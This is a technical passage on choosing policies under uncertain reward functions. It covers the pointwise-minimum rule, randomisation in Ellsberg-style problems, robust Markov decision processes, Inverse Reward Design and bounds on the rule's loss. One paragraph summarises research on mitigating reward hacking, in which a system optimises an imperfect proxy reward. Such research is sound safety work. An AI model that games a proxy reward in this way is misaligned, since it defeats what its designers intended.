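This result shows that randomising can help, but not that it helps in most problems. There was no reason to randomise in the earlier example of a dial that could take any setting between 0 and 2, because the middle setting did better than a coin toss between the two ends. The A, B, C problem has no action halfway between A and B, so a coin toss between them takes the place of one.

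### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's reply

Decision theorists have argued about this coin since Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described choices between bets with known and unknown odds that no assignment of probabilities could explain. Ellsberg maintained that people made these choices deliberately and in an orderly way.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes a problem almost the same as the A, B, C problem. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and a second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The player bets on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn from its urn. If a win is worth 10, the bet on white is worth 4.9. The bet on green is worth between 0 and 10, depending on the second urn, and the bet on yellow is worth 10 minus that. The lowest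 possible values of the three bets are 4.9, 0 and 0, so the pointwise-minimum policy bets on white.

Many people also bet on white, but no single estimate of the odds can justify that choice. Under any estimate, either green or yellow has a chance of at least 50%, so betting on that colour is better than betting on white, which has a 49% chance.

In a reply published the same year, Howard Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whether the ball is green or yellow, the coin has a 50% chance of picking its colour. The player's chance of winning is therefore 50% whatever the urn contains, so the bet on white is worse. Kuzmics and colleagues point to a more general result, based on a 1947 theorem of Wald's. A person who can randomise, and who sticks to the outcome, can always choose in a way that some set of probabilities would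 justify, however much that person dislikes unknown odds.

*Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) grants that Raiffa's argument is widely accepted but finds three problems with it. One is that in Ellsberg's original questions the player could not choose both the urn and the colour, and so had nothing to randomise over. This problem does not arise for a decision-maker who can choose either A or B. Another is that the player may not keep to the result of the toss. The third concerns the order in which the player thinks about the two events.

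Raiffa works out the value of the toss separately for each colour of ball, as if the ball had already been drawn. But a player can equally well work it out for each side of the coin. Heads leaves a bet on green and tails a bet on yellow, both at unknown odds. If each bet is worth 0 to a very cautious player, a coin toss between them is also worth 0. Saito regards both approaches as legitimate, but thinks the second makes more sense for someone who expects the draw to come after the toss.

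These two calculations give the two sides of the inequality above. Taking the balls one at a time gives the worst-case value, and taking the sides of the coin one at a time gives the return under the pointwise minimum. The rule still gives the correct value of a coin toss for someone who expects to face the full uncertainty again after the coin has landed.

### Four accounts of the order of events

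Most economists start from the theory in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Their decision-maker has a set of probability distributions rather than one, and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under their axiom of uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The theory uses Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which the uncertain facts are revealed before the coin lands. If the set contains every possible weighting of the two reward functions, the coin toss between A and B is worth 5, in line with Raiffa's view.

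But the coin toss is worth 5 only if it is one of the options. Offered just A, B and C, the same decision-maker values them at 0, 0 and 3 and takes C. So the theory agrees with the pointwise-minimum rule when the options are all single actions, and with the minimax policy when they include the coin toss. Kuzmics and colleagues make the same point about the urns, where this family of theories says a player may bet on white only if the coin toss is not offered as a choice.

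Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the order of the two events doesn't matter. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that this is true for a person with a single probability distribution. They add that for people who dislike unknown odds, the assumed order rules out some plausible choices, and they build a theory with the order reversed.

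Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, had already shown that whether people prefer to randomise depends on the framework. They study people with non-additive beliefs, whose weights for "green" and "yellow" can add up to less than the weight for "green or yellow". In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, such people may strictly prefer to randomise. A framework like Leonard Savage's has no separate stages, and a full description of the world includes both how the coin lands and the colour of the ball. In that framework, the same people are indifferent to randomising, unless they prefer one randomising device to another with the same probabilities. The coin toss between A and B is then worth no more than A or B alone.

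Saito lets the decision-maker's own view settle the matter. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the person believes that randomising removes the uncertainty. For a single decision, and a person who considers every weighting of the candidates possible, Saito's formula for the value of a random choice becomes

$$\delta \min_i \sum_a \pi(a)\, r_i(a) \;+\; (1-\delta) \sum_a \pi(a)\, \min_i r_i(a),$$

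which is a weighted average of the worst-case value and the return under the pointwise minimum. For the coin toss this comes to $5\delta$. The coin toss is better than C if $\delta$ is above $0.6$, and C is better if $\delta$ is below $0.6$. Raiffa's argument takes $\delta$ to be 1, and the rule takes it to be 0. Saito thinks that both extremes are unusual and that most people are somewhere between them. The formula also implies that people with the same $\delta$ will look more cautious when someone else picks the colour for them, as long as $\delta$ is above 0, because they lose the chance to randomise.

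Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain partial protection by the order of moves. In their model, nature first picks a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions. The person then acts, and nature picks one distribution from the scenario afterwards. Suppose the A, B, C problem has two scenarios. The probability that the first reward function is correct lies between 0 and $0.2$ in one, and between $0.8$ and 1 in the other. In the first scenario, the lowest expected reward is 0 for A and 8 for B, so a coin toss between them is worth 4. The two figures are swapped in the second scenario, so the coin toss is worth 4 in either case. This is better than C but below the 5 that Raiffa's argument gives.

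If each scenario had covered a range of width $w$, the coin toss would have been worth $5(1-w)$. When $w = 0$, nature has settled everything before the toss, and the value is 5. When $w = 1$, a single scenario covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so nature has settled nothing before the toss and the value is 0, as under the pointwise minimum. C is the better choice when $w$ is above $0.4$.

The case for a width of 0 is strong when the reward function is unknown but fixed. The correct function is already settled before the coin toss, even if nobody learns it until later, so nature has nothing left to pick. Someone who still values the toss at 0 has to accept an action that is worse than the toss under every candidate, which is a serious drawback for a rule whose appeal is safety. Kuzmics and colleagues note that theories sensitive to timing violate the principle that an option which is better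 in every state should be preferred.

### Keeping to the result of the toss

Suppose the coin lands heads. The policy now calls for A, whose worst-case value is 0, while C is still available and would guarantee 3. Someone who applies the minimax criterion again will switch to C, and so will end up with 3 whichever way the coin lands. Or they could keep tossing the coin. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that this could go on forever, or end with a bet on white after all.

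This is a failure of dynamic consistency, which requires people to carry out their plans when they have learned nothing relevant to those plans. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that a dynamically consistent person must be indifferent to a coin toss that comes before the uncertainty resolves. Such a person can strictly prefer some coin tosses that come afterwards, when there is no unknown bet left to reconsider. A preference for Raiffa's coin is therefore dynamically consistent only if the coin is tossed after the uncertainty resolves.

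Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and describe people who dislike an early toss. Suppose somebody who knows neither city can bet on whether it is warm in Athens or on whether it is warm in Beijing. A bet on Athens depends on one unknown temperature. If a coin first decides between the two bets, both temperatures matter, and the player still ends up with a bet at unknown odds. In their theory, an early toss is never worth more than the better of the two bets. They see it as an advantage that their decision-maker never randomises over inferior options when a better one is available. Ke and Zhang's decision-maker may do so, and then regard whichever option the coin selects as worse than the one passed over.

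Someone who thinks the two reward functions are equally likely has no reason to overrule the coin, because A is still worth 5 to them after it lands, against 3 for C. But B is also worth 5, so they did not need a coin. The toss helps only someone who cares about the worst case, and that person is also the most tempted to overrule it.

Commitment is easier for a policy that runs without supervision. The designer chooses the probabilities once, the system draws a random number each time and acts on it, and nobody reconsiders. Kuzmics and colleagues tested something close to this by offering some players a fourth bet, in which a third party would toss the coin after drawing the balls and place the bet for them. With this bet, neither the order of events nor a change of mind could remove the protection. Even so, 20 of 54 players bet on white, and only 14 chose the coin.

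Other players first watched two short videos that explained the coin bet, one by colour of ball and the other by side of the coin. In this group, 13 of 56 (23%) bet on white and 31 chose the coin. Among players who were offered no coin bet but were told they could imagine a coin toss, the share betting on white was 45% without the videos and 58% with them, a rise small enough to be chance. The groups were small, but the gap between 23% and 58% is hard to attribute to chance. An imaginary coin was evidently a poor substitute for a toss that somebody else would carry out and enforce. Nearly a quarter of the players offered the coin still bet on white just after watching the argument against it, a choice that no theory of aversion to unknown odds can explain.

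Some organisations have unrelated reasons to avoid randomising. Wu and colleagues mention that other road users need to predict what a self-driving car will do, and that engineers find it harder to debug an industrial system that behaves differently each time. In a supply chain, an action may stand for the layout of a factory, which a company can't change at random each day. Where such reasons rule out the coin toss, C is again the right choice.

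## Why does the rule fail over several steps and under chance?

Over several steps, a policy can balance one candidate's low rewards against another's high ones without randomizing. Suppose the A, B, C choice comes up on Monday and again on Tuesday, with C still giving a reward of 3. The same reward function is correct on both days, the decision-maker doesn't see Monday's reward before choosing on Tuesday, and the return is the undiscounted total. Taking A on Monday and B on Tuesday gives a return of 10 under either function, all from Monday under the first and all from Tuesday under the second. The pointwise-minimum policy takes C twice, for a return of 6.

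No policy can guarantee more than 10. The rewards under the two functions add up to 10 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. Over two days, a policy's returns under the two functions therefore add up to at most 20, so the lower one is at most 10.

### Four places for the minimum

The rule takes a minimum for each action. Other planners take it for each state, after averaging over the actions that the policy might choose there, or for each trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The worst-case value takes it once, for the policy as a whole. If each day counts as a state, these four methods score three plans as follows:

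| Plan | Per action | Per state | Per trajectory | Per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on both days | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Each day, a fair coin between A and B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The coin gives an expected reward of 5 each day under both functions, so the minimums for each state add up to 10 over two days. The coin produces four equally likely trajectories. Two of them take A once and B once, and earn 10 under both functions. The other two take the same action twice, and earn 20 under one function and 0 under the other. The minimum totals for the four trajectories are therefore 10, 10, 0 and 0, which average 5.

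Each column gives the right score against a different reward player. The "per action" player picks a function after seeing each action. The "per state" player picks again each day, knowing the policy's probabilities but not how the coin lands. The "per trajectory" player picks once, after the run is over. The last column matches the decision-maker's actual problem, in which one function is correct from the start.

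Of the four ways to take the minimum, per action always gives the lowest score and per policy the highest, though ties are possible. Either the per-state or the per-trajectory score can be the higher of the two. Taking A and then B scores 0 per state and 10 per trajectory, while the daily coin scores 10 per state and 5 per trajectory.

A minimum per trajectory also depends on how the actions on different days are correlated, which has no effect on expected returns. Suppose a single coin toss on Monday determines the actions on both days. If the decision-maker repeats Monday's action on Tuesday, every trajectory has a lowest total of 0. If they switch to the other action, every trajectory has a lowest total of 10. Both plans choose A and B with equal probability on each day, as two separate tosses do, so all three plans have the same visit frequencies and a worst-case value of 10.

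With more days, the gap between the last two columns shrinks relative to the totals. Over 100 days, a daily coin has a worst-case value of 500 and scores about 460 per trajectory, because heads and tails tend to come up about equally often. The coin still scores 0 per action, so the rule still selects C, which earns 300.

### A plan that needs no coin

Taking A and then B earns exactly 10 whichever function is correct, provided that the decision-maker keeps to the plan on Tuesday. It therefore avoids one complaint about the coin toss, which was that it leaves a person with 0 half the time. A clinic or factory that can't randomise can also use this plan. For a single decision in a known state, the rule was exact for anyone who couldn't randomise, but over two days it can fail for them too.

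Discounting makes it slightly harder to do well under both reward functions. If Tuesday's rewards are multiplied by $\gamma$, A followed by B earns 10 under the first function and $10\gamma$ under the second. The smaller total, $10\gamma$, is still more than the $3 + 3\gamma$ from choosing C twice, as long as $\gamma$ is above $3/7$.

If the choice repeats forever, a fixed plan can earn the same total under both functions. Each day, the decision-maker calculates the discounted total so far under each function and takes the action that pays under whichever is behind. These totals depend only on its own past actions, so it doesn't need to observe any rewards. If $\gamma$ is at least $1/2$, the remaining days are always worth enough to close the gap, and the two totals converge. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they converge to the minimax value of 50, while taking C every day earns 30. A policy that looks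 only at the current state can reach 50 only by randomizing, which is unnecessary if the policy keeps track of past actions.

### Chance in the environment

Randomness in the environment can also mix the rewards. Suppose a decision-maker chooses once between an exit, which gives a reward of 3 under both reward functions, and a door. Behind the door, a fair coin flip sends the decision-maker to the left or right room. The left room gives 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and the right room does the reverse. Going through the door therefore has an expected return of 5 under both functions. But the lower reward in each room is 0, so the rule scores the door at 0 and selects the exit.

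The minimum per state fails here too, and so does the minimum per trajectory. Each run ends in only one room, and whichever room that is, one of the functions gives it 0. Only the minimum for the whole policy gives the correct 5.

A clinic could face this problem if a drug helps one of two equally common kinds of patient, but nobody knows which. The drug helps half the patients either way. A planner who assumes the worst separately for each patient concludes that it helps none, and instead chooses a drug with a small but certain benefit.

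The rule was exact for a single decision without randomising, but that result assumes that the reward depends only on the action, not on the next state. If the designer records an expected reward of 5 for choosing the door, rather than 10 or 0 for entering a room, the pointwise minimum for the door is 5 and the rule gives the right answer. Grand-Clément shows that replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average never changes a policy's return, but it can change the pointwise minimum, as it does for the door.

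### A minimum in every state

The standard way to plan for the worst case over many steps puts a minimum into the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_i \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

This robust Bellman recursion mixes the actions before taking the minimum in each state, so it is less pessimistic than the pointwise-minimum rule. In the two-day problem, its policy is to choose by coin toss each day, and it correctly gives a value of 10.

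A small change to the problem makes the recursion fail. Suppose Monday offers only A and C, and Tuesday offers only B and C. On Monday, any chance of taking A lowers that day's reward under the second function, so the recursion chooses C. On Tuesday, any chance of taking B lowers that day's reward under the first function, so it chooses C again and returns a value of 6. But A followed by B still earns 10 under both functions. Neither day offers both A and B to mix, and the recursion doesn't account for the way the two days balance each other.

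Gadot and colleagues found that taking a minimum per state solves the problem for an enlarged set of candidates. Nothing in the calculation reveals this. Checking for convergence does not help, because the recursion converges for every set of candidates, and each pass multiplies its error by at most $\gamma$.

The same thing happens when transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) gives an example in which two states have the same unknown distribution over next states. Treating the states separately allows the two distributions to differ, which the original problem rules out. To prevent this, the paper writes every transition as a mixture of a few shared factors and lets only the factors vary independently. A bad value for one factor then affects many states at once, but the opponent can no longer choose the worst case for each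 state separately.

The relative size of the enlarged set depends on the number of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a ball with the cube that encloses it, and notes that the ratio of their volumes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cube is 1.27 times as large as the ball in two dimensions and about 400 times as large in ten. Volume exaggerates the harm, however, because a policy's worst-case value depends only on the worst point in the set. In $n$ dimensions the cube's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so in ten dimensions the enlargement multiplies the worst-case loss by at most about 3.2.

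### What a ball of reward functions costs a policy

The earlier example of a budget of errors measured distance by the square root of the sum of squared differences. Gadot and colleagues' result covers a whole family of distances. For a number $p \ge 1$, the $p$-norm of a list of numbers $x$ is

$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |x_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest absolute value in the list. Let the candidates be all reward functions within a distance $\alpha$ of a best guess $r_0$ in this norm, and let $q$ be the number for which $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The worst-case value is then

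$$W(\pi) = J(\pi, r_0) - \alpha\, \|\mu_\pi\|_q.$$

The loss is $\alpha$ times a norm of the visit frequencies, so policies that spread their visits lose less. With $p = 1$, the reductions in reward can total at most $\alpha$. The reward player applies the full reduction to the state-action pair the policy visits most, so the loss is $\alpha$ times the highest frequency. With $p = \infty$, every reward can fall by $\alpha$, so the loss is $\alpha$ times the total frequency.

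At $\gamma = 0.9$ the frequencies add up to 10. If a policy divides its visits equally among some number of state-action pairs, it loses the following amounts:

| Method of scoring | 1 pair | 4 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loss, $p = \infty$ | $10\alpha$ | $10\alpha$ | $10\alpha$ |
| True loss, $p = 2$ | $10\alpha$ | $5\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| True loss, $p = 1$ | $10\alpha$ | $2.5\alpha$ | $0.1\alpha$ |
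| Pointwise minimum, any $p$ | $10\alpha$ | $10\alpha$ | $10\alpha$ |

As in the earlier example, the pointwise minimum is $r_0 - \alpha$ everywhere, so every policy loses the same amount and the rule returns a policy that is optimal for the best guess. Making $\alpha$ ten times larger for safety lowers the promised value but doesn't change the policy.

Suppose one policy stays at a single pair and earns 1 per step under the best guess, while another spreads its visits equally over 100 pairs and earns 0.95 per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 2$, the worst-case values are $10 - 1 = 9$ and $9.5 - 0.1 = 9.4$. But the rule ranks the first policy higher for any value of $\alpha$.

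This argument requires every policy to have the same total frequency, which is true when the process is endless and rewards are discounted. If the process ends at a goal and there is no discounting, a longer route has more visits, and the rule subtracts $\alpha$ for each one. Suppose a route of 4 steps earns 10 in total, a route of 10 steps earns 12, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The rule scores them at 8 and 7 and selects the short route. With $p = 2$ and no pair visited twice, the true worst-case values are $10 - 0.5\sqrt{4} = 9$ and $12 - 0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 10.4$, so the long route is better. The rule ignored uncertainty in the endless problem, but it is too cautious here. Uncertainty also affects the rule's choices if some rewards have a wider margin of error than others, because $m$ is then further below the best guess at those pairs.

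Planning with a separate ball for each state falls between the two, because a policy can then reduce its loss by mixing actions within a state but not by visiting more states.

### Experiments with visit frequencies

Gadot and colleagues compared a separate ball for each state with one ball for the whole reward function. They generated random problems with 5, 10 and 15 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and computed a policy for each kind of ball over a range of radii. They tested the policies on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the best guess, with errors correlated across states and actions. They scored each policy by its average return in the worst 5% of tests.

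Planning for one ball gave better scores, and the choice of radius mattered less. All the problems came from a single random seed, so the experiment illustrates the theory but does not show how often or by how much one method outperforms the other. The comparison did not include the pointwise-minimum rule, but the theory implies that, with the same margin of error everywhere, the rule returns the policy that either method gives at a radius of zero.

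A second experiment used two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and making a four-legged robot walk forward. The reward function penalised small accelerations of the car and positions near the robot's centre line, in each case only within a certain range. This range was 1 during training, and in the tests it varied from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot. The researchers compared their method with a standard learning algorithm and with one that trained on many different ranges, using 10 seeds each. Their method did best when the test range was far from 1.

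It also beat the standard algorithm when the test range was 1, where there was no change to be robust against. Gadot and colleagues observe that penalties of this kind can improve average performance for other reasons, so some of the gain in the other tests may have little to do with the worst case.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply similar reasoning to a different set of candidate reward functions. Their designer has a reference policy and a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the correct reward function. The candidates are all the functions that have a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Every function is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over those visits. A policy's worst-case value rises with its proxy reward and falls as its visit frequencies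 move away from those of the reference policy.

For this set, the pointwise minimum can undo the whole purpose of the method. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, the reference policy visits them equally often, the proxy gives +1 to half of them and −1 to the rest, and $\rho = 0.6$. Every candidate gives the reference policy an average reward of 0, because of the scaling. The lowest reward that any candidate gives to a pair works out as

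$$m = 0.6 \times \text{proxy} - 0.8\sqrt{98} \approx 0.6 \times \text{proxy} - 7.9.$$

The rule therefore scores the reference policy at −7.9 per step, although its true worst-case value is 0. A candidate that gives one pair such a low reward has to give higher rewards elsewhere, and the pointwise minimum leaves those out. The resulting reward is the proxy multiplied by 0.6 and shifted by a constant, so the rule returns the proxy-optimal policy, which Liu and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

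Liu and colleagues tested their method in simulations that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management. They report higher worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. However, they measured the worst case over the same set that their method optimises, which favours their method. In a fairer test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 reward functions at random for each of several correlations. Their method's returns were also higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

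### The minimum in Inverse Reward Design

One experiment seems to favour taking the minimum at every step. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a robot's reward function with only grass, dirt and a target in mind. The robot later meets lava. The function might give lava any value, because the training map had no lava and the value made no difference there. The method therefore treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted. It identifies which reward functions would have led to similarly good behaviour in training and samples candidates from them.

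The robot then plans a route that does well in the worst case over the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Writing $\xi$ for a route and $s_t$ for the states along it, they are

$$\max_\xi \min_i \sum_t r_i(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i r_i(s_t).$$

The left side is the minimum per trajectory. If the robot follows one fixed route and its moves never fail, that route is the only possible trajectory, so this minimum is the route's true worst-case value. The right side is the pointwise-minimum rule. The paper calls it "more conservative" because a different function can supply the reward at each step.

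The minimum per step was nevertheless "substantially more robust" in a preliminary comparison made to choose a planner for the main experiment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because the sample was incomplete. A minimum per trajectory requires a single sampled function that contains the worst case for every kind of terrain, whereas a minimum per step can take the worst case for lava from one function and the worst case for grass from another.

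A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are three kinds of terrain, and each sampled function has a 10% chance of capturing the worst case for each kind, independently of the others. In a sample of 50 functions, there is about a 98% chance that the worst case for every kind appears, but only about a 5% chance that at least one function captures all three.

So combining rewards from different candidates, which is an error when the list of candidates is complete, can make up for functions missing from the list. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the main experiment used a score that can make caution look like success. The test maps were 5% lava, and the score was the share of runs in which the robot touched any, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that risk-averse planning also avoids potentially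 good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

In the main experiment, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward function literally. It did so even when the designer had given it no direct way to recognise lava, though all the methods did worse when the robot had to classify the terrain before evaluating it. This supports planning for uncertainty in general, but it doesn't show where it is better to take the minimum, because the comparison robot used no minimum.

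Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured lost reward as well. On 12-by-12 grids, he compared planning with each state's minimum reward over 10 or 100 sampled reward functions to planning with the average reward minus a penalty for variance. A moderate variance penalty gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. Both kinds of planner could be so cautious that the robot stayed in safe cells near the start instead of going to its goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The robot could also ask a simulated designer which of several reward functions worked best in a given map. Once the answers had identified the correct function, the cautious planner no longer lost any reward.

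### If the decision-maker sees the rewards

The benefit of such information is clearest when every reward is visible. In Grand-Clément's problem of two actions with swapped rewards of 1 and 0, learning from the first reward raised the guaranteed return from 5 to 9.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. For any discount factor, the learner's advantage over the coin is

$$\Big(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) - \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

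This is 4.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 49.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the rule's promised value is 0 in both cases.

A simple repair is to apply the rule again after each observation. Both actions start with a lowest reward of 0, so the decision-maker picks either one, sees a 1 or a 0, and crosses out the function that the reward contradicts. The pointwise minimum of the remaining list is then the correct function. Even if the first pick was wrong, the return is 9.

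In the A, B, C problem, this repair has no effect. The rule selects C, which gives a reward of 3 under both functions, so the observed reward rules out neither and the rule selects C forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 30. Choosing between A and B by a coin toss on the first day reveals the correct function and gives an expected return of $5 + 90 = 95$ under both. The rule never selects A or B because it scores an action by its lowest reward, not by what the decision-maker could learn from it.

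Learning takes only a single day here, so it has no effect on the long-run average reward. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows more generally that if a learning algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than time, the algorithm can be converted into a policy with the best possible worst-case average reward, even if the uncertainty at different states is linked.

The guarantee of 95 depends on knowing that the correct reward function is one of exactly two. If their averages are also possible, seeing the rewards no longer helps, and the guarantee falls back to 50. Adding the averages doesn't change the pointwise minimum, so the rule still takes C and earns 30.

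## How much can the rule lose?

In the A, B, C problem, the rule gets 3 out of a possible 5, or 60% of the minimax value. In other problems it gets almost none.

### A ratio with no limit

Suppose there is one decision and $n$ candidate reward functions. Each of $n$ risky actions gives a reward of 1 under its own reward function and 0 under the others, and a safe action gives a small reward $c$ under all of them. The lowest reward is 0 for every risky action and $c$ for the safe one, so the rule selects the safe action and gets $c$. Picking a risky action uniformly at random gives an expected reward of $1/n$ under every function. If $c$ is below $1/n$, no policy can guarantee more, because a risky action's rewards under the $n$ functions add up to 1 and the safe action's add up to $nc$, which is less than 1.

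The minimax value is therefore $1/(nc)$ times what the rule earns. With 10 functions and $c = 0.001$, this ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as $c$ shrinks.

The difference between the two values is less dramatic, since it is always below $1/n$. But a small change to the problem makes the difference large as well. Let each risky action pay 0 under its own function and 1 under all the others, like ten warehouses that would each flood under a different forecast. The lowest reward of every risky action is still 0, so the rule still takes the safe action, while a random choice now earns $(n-1)/n$:

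| Number of candidates | Rule, with $c = 0.001$ | Minimax value if each risky action pays under one candidate | Minimax value if each risky action fails under one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Over several steps, the ratio has no upper limit, even for someone who can't randomise. In the two-day version of the A, B, C problem, choosing A and then B earns 10 whatever C's reward is, while the rule earns twice C's reward, which can be arbitrarily small.

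Wu and colleagues prove a more general result about policies that never randomise. When a limited number of final rewards can fall below their best guesses, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case reward, unless P = NP. The pointwise-minimum rule runs in polynomial time, so this result applies to it. They do find an algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best value when there are only two steps and only one reward can fall.

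### A bound on the loss

The loss in a particular problem depends on where the candidates disagree. Let $\pi^*$ be a minimax policy. The rule's policy does at least as well under $m$ as $\pi^*$ does, because it is optimal for $m$, and its worst-case value is at least its return under $m$. So

$$W(\pi_m) \;\ge\; J(\pi_m, m) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*, m).$$

Subtracting each side from the minimax value $W(\pi^*)$ gives

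$$W(\pi^*) - W(\pi_m) \;\le\; \min_j \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\big[r_j(s,a) - m(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side measures only how much the candidates disagree along the minimax policy's path. Suppose all candidates agree about grass but assign lava rewards anywhere from −100 to 0. If a minimax policy stays on the grass, every term in the sum is zero and the rule is exact.

In the A, B, C problem, the coin toss visits A and B with frequency $1/2$ each. The first candidate is 10 above $m$ at A and equal to it at B, so its sum is 5. The second candidate's sum is also 5, so the bound is 5, but the rule loses only 2. The bound is loose because the last step of the derivation drops the difference between the 3 that the rule's policy earns under $m$ and the 0 that the coin toss earns. In the two-room problem, where the only policy earns 1 in total but 0 under $m$, the bound is 1 and the loss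 is 0. In this case, the first step of the derivation makes the bound loose.

For the ball of reward functions studied by Gadot and colleagues, with radius $\alpha$ and norm $p$, the bound becomes

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \|\mu_{\pi^*}\|_q\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 2$, this is $9\alpha$ if the minimax policy divides its visits equally among 100 state-action pairs, and zero if it always stays at one pair.

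The main drawback of the bound is that it uses the minimax policy, which someone who follows the rule doesn't have. A cruder version avoids this. Suppose there are $N$ candidates and all their rewards lie in a range of width $R$. At every state and action, at least one candidate equals $m$ and the others are at most $R$ above it. The average disagreement is then at most $(1 - 1/N)R$, and the smallest of the $N$ sums is no larger than their average, so

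$$W(\pi^*) - W(\pi_m) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)\frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a single decision, the bound does not include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss in the warehouse example is then within $c$ of the bound, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the candidates.

### Why costs give a better ratio

The ratio does have an upper bound when the numbers are costs. *Constructing Representative Scenarios to Approximate Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Goerigk, 2018) discusses the rule for problems such as finding a shortest path, where the decision-maker picks a set of items and wants the lowest worst-case total cost. The rule assigns each item its highest cost in any scenario, then minimises the total. With $N$ scenarios and no negative costs, the solution's worst-case cost is at most $N$ times the lowest possible.

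This is because an item's highest cost is never more than the sum of its $N$ costs. For the best solution, the total of these highest costs is therefore at most the sum of the solution's totals in the $N$ scenarios, which is at most $N$ times its worst-case total. The argument also covers random policies and decisions over many steps, because visit frequencies are never negative. No similar argument works for rewards, because an action's lowest reward can be zero however large its other rewards are.

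Goerigk proves a second limit for a decision-maker who doesn't randomise. If no solution contains more than $k$ items, the rule's worst-case cost is at most $k$ times the best achievable, however many scenarios there are. When $k = 1$, the ratio is 1, which agrees with the earlier result that the rule is exact for a single decision without randomising.

Subtracting every reward from 10 turns the A, B, C problem into one about costs. C then has a cost of 7 and the coin toss has a cost of 5, so the rule's cost is 1.4 times the minimax cost. With two scenarios, this ratio can be at most 2. The rule still chooses C and still does worse than the minimax policy by 2. A ratio depends on where zero is, and the zero point is arbitrary in many problems, so the difference between the two values is usually safer to report.

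### A check that needs no minimax solver

The optimal return under any mixture of the candidates caps the minimax value, so subtracting the worst-case value of the rule's policy gives a limit on the loss:

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\pi_m) \;\le\; \max_\pi J(\pi, r_\lambda) - W(\pi_m).$$

In the A, B, C problem, the equal mixture gives a cap of 5, so the rule loses at most 2, and it does lose 2. The disagreement along the path gives a looser bound of 5.

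The cap depends heavily on the weights. With 70% of the weight on the first candidate, A earns 7, so the cap is 7 and the check allows a loss of up to 4. Equal weights can also be a poor choice. If a third candidate gives 100 to every action, the minimax value remains 5 because that candidate is never the worst one, but the equal mixture now gives A a reward of 36.7. A sensible start is to put the weight on the candidates under which the rule's policy does worst.

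One of Goerigk's examples shows the difference this makes. The task is to choose two of four items, and the costs are as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second scenario | 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Third scenario | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest cost | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The rule chooses items 1 and 4, which have the two lowest numbers in the last row. Their highest costs add up to 12, but their total cost never exceeds 10, which it reaches in the second scenario. For costs, the cap becomes a floor, meaning a total that every pair must reach or exceed in at least one scenario. Averaging the three scenarios gives a floor of 8, so another pair could still be better. No pair costs less than 10 in the second scenario, so putting all the weight there gives a floor of 10 and proves that the rule's choice is optimal.

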